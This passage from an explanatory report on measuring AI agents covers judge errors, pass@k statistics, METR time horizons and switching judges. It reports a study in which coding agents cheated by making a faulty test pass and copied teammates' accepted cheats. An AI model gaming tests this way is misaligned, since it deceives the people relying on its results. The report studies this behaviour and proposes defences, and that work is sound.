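Δ is a per-token average and is normally below zero. As the model learns to write such answers unprompted, Δ moves towards zero. In each of the four runs, Δ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, so it gave no useful warning. However, Δ measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

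The experiments show how a judge's errors can grow under training, but they used small models, and the weakest judges are now old. They don't show how often this happens when the leading companies train their largest models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A verdict can influence other agents without training if they see which work was accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming task in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

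Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Even in the first round, when this file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced much of this to a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file and without the sentence.

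Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To separate the effect of the label from that of the code, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, a model reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission to cheat. Rejecting the cheat removes that permission, but agents can still learn the method from the code.

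This effect depends heavily on the model. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore don't show how often agents start cheating in ordinary work.

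Evidence is mixed on whether the cheating habit lasts. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw its six neighbours' code without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

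Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than after. When an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before then.

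If several agents were updating the firm's invoicing program, the firm could run each version on the held-back invoices before telling the other agents that the version had passed. It could also keep rejected versions out of the shared file, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops the copying. Starting each new task in a fresh conversation takes little effort and, judging by the experiment with written notes, would remove most of the carry-over.

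## Reporting change over time

After testing two agents, a firm has a list of passes and fails for each. To say which agent is better, it must reduce each list to a few figures and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

The success rate on one attempt is the share of runs that pass. If an agent passes a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds) is 98%, and its pass^3 (the chance that all three succeed) is 42%.

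The formulas behind these figures hold for a single task. They give wrong results when an evaluator applies them to a benchmark's average success rate, because some tasks are much harder than others. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

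Suppose GPT-5 passes each of the mixed tasks half the time. Its average success rate is 50%, and applying the formulas to that average gives a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. Applying them to each task and then averaging gives a pass@3 of (100 + 0 + 87.5)/3 = 62.5% and a pass^3 of (100 + 0 + 12.5)/3 = 37.5%. The agent is therefore more consistent than the average success rate suggests, and retrying helps much less.

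It is better to estimate both measures for each task and then average them. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Three successes in six runs give a pass@3 of 95% and a pass^3 of 5%. Estimates for one task are rough, but the errors partly cancel over many tasks. They don't cancel if the runs share a fault. Anthropic warns that runs which fail for the same reason, such as too little memory on the machine, aren't independent.

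### How much of a gain could be chance

Suppose the firm in the invoicing example runs two agents once each on 50 software tasks (the numbers are invented). The old agent passes 35 (70%) and the new one 38 (76%). The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 50] = 8.9 points,

so the 95% interval for the six-point gain runs from −11 to +23 points. At these pass rates, the firm would need about 420 tasks for the interval around a six-point gain to exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size, it would need about 850.

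Because both agents did the same tasks, the firm can narrow the interval by comparing them task by task. Suppose both passed 33 tasks and both failed 10. Of the remaining seven, the new agent alone passed five and the old agent alone passed two. The standard error is now √(7 − 3²/50) / 50, or 5.2 points, and the interval runs from −4 to +16 points, which still includes zero. If each of those seven tasks were equally likely to favor either agent, a split of 5–2 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 45% of the time.

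Running the same tasks again reduces the margin of error less than adding tasks does. With the mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks in the GPT-5 example, one run on each of 50 tasks gives a margin of about 14 points either way. Six runs on each reduce it only to 12, because they add no information about tasks outside the 50. One run on each of 300 tasks takes the same total number of runs and gives a margin of 6.

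Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start for a new agent, since early changes often have large effects. Mature agents need larger or harder sets. Scores rise more slowly near the top because only the hardest tasks remain. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests of single-step coding didn't measure the model's gains on longer tasks. Once an agent nearly always passes a task, Anthropic suggests moving that task to a separate set used to detect lost abilities.

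### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people, not the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and people look for reward hacking, and reviewers rescore runs where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

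P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 (invented numbers), the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour.

METR chooses a harness for each model after testing on a small separate set of tasks, so a rise in the horizon can come from a better harness as well as a better model.

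The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them so that programs could score them. Automatic scoring makes 1,000 runs per model practical and lets METR apply the same standard to models released years apart. But the results are weaker evidence about work that needs judgment, and the horizon was much shorter when success was judged by maintainers rather than by tests.

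*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

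The growth rate is more certain than the length of the horizon, partly because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour work week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Such an error would leave the doubling time unchanged if it multiplied every horizon by the same factor. If METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, however, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

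A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult the tasks were for the models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

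### Progress that someone has to judge

Kinniment and colleagues also included a few tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. A count of useful designs would have missed this progress because it would have been zero both times.

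The Remote Labor Index, a broader judged measure, tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work, and the score is the share of results they judge to be at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%.

A higher score on a later test could come partly from a better harness, more computation per project or more lenient evaluators. The pass mark can also make progress look more sudden than it is. An agent's score doesn't rise while its work improves from useless to nearly acceptable, and then a small further improvement can make many projects pass.

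OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how often agents succeed at work that OpenAI researchers give them. It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI described an earlier version of the grading in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An "agentic classifier", apparently a model judge that gathers its own evidence, decided whether each task had succeeded. Task length was the estimated time a person would need, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such exclusions can greatly skew the reported success rate. In an invented example where 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain, the reported rate is 30/65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30%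 to 65%.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method to compare March and October. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could greatly affect the average success rate, because between August and mid-October agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers had at first delegated only serving code and later made 39% of their requests about monitoring, the average would have risen from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. That example is extreme, but researchers do learn which work agents handle well. Reporting each type of task separately, or weighting October's results by March's mix of tasks, would remove this effect.

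OpenAI's figures seem to conflict with METR's, since agents with a time horizon of a working week should complete far more than 46% of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

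Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they need longer than the researchers who work on it every day. OpenAI's tasks are also less clearly defined, and a run that needed one hint doesn't count as unaided. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The comparison is good evidence that METR's horizon overstates the length of everyday research tasks that agents can do alone, but Naam's 33 isn't a reliable conversion factor.

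The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's own index. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The index relies partly on ratings by Claude, so self-preference bias could inflate the percentages. If Anthropic changed the version of Claude that gives the ratings, that could also affect the trend.

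### Changing the judge or rubric midway

Evaluators sometimes have to replace a judge because a better model appears or the provider withdraws the old one. Before switching, they should save a fixed set of old outputs, along with the old judge's full inputs and verdicts. The new judge then grades the same outputs, and the evaluators report how its verdicts differ from the old ones.

Suppose the firm's old judge passed 60% of 200 notes by the old agent, and the new judge passes 78% of 200 notes by the new agent (the numbers are invented). The notes seem to have improved by 18 points. The firm then has each judge mark the other agent's notes as well:

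| | Old agent's notes | New agent's notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| New judge | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

The new judge's pass rate on the old notes is ten points higher than the old judge's, so ten points of the 18-point gain come from the change of judge. If the new judge passes 26 notes that the old judge failed and fails 6 that the old judge passed, the 95% interval for this difference is about 5 to 15 points. The interval for the remaining eight-point gain is −1 to +17 if the two sets of notes are separate samples.

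The two judges' scores show roughly the same gain here. If the old judge's scores had shown no gain and the new judge's a gain of 15 points, the new judge might be favouring the new agent's style, and people would have to label notes from both agents. In either case, the firm should measure the new judge's error rates again.

The fixed set should contain good and bad work from several agents, because a new judge may be more lenient with only some of it. Statistical corrections can also affect some models more than others. In March 2026 METR reported that fixing a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so subtracting the same percentage from every model would have distorted the trend.

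A new rubric needs the same treatment, but it may also change what the score means. If the firm adds a penalty for false statements about tax rates, a lower score on the old notes reflects a stricter standard. The firm should start a new series and show both series where they overlap. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it similarly published the old and new estimates side by side, and it acknowledged that the change slightly altered the quantity it was estimating. If the judge and the rubric must both change, the firm should change one at a time and mark the fixed set after each change.

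### A model report

The firm's report on its two agents might look like this. The checked results come from three runs on each of 100 software tasks, and the judged results come from the 200 notes each agent wrote. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked: success on one attempt | 62% | 71% | +9 (1 to 17) |
| Checked: at least one success in three | 78% | 84% | +6 (−2 to 14) |
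| Checked: three successes in three | 45% | 57% | +12 (2 to 22) |
| Judged: note is clear, new judge | 70% | 78% | +8 (−1 to 17) |
| Judged: note is clear, old judge | 60% | 66% | +6 (−3 to 15) |

Beneath the table, the firm should state:

- the version of each model and harness, the limits on time and tokens, and whether these were the same for both agents
- when it last changed the tasks or tests, and how many runs it excluded and why
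- the version of each judge and rubric, and each judge's error rates on labelled notes from each agent
- how many changes that passed the tests people reviewed, and how many they accepted
- that the intervals for the judged results cover sampling error but not the judges' mistakes.

The firm can conclude from this table that the new agent passes more of its software tests and does so more consistently, but not yet that the notes are clearer. Averaging 71% and 78% into one score would hide that difference, and the average would rise whenever the firm switched to a more lenient judge.
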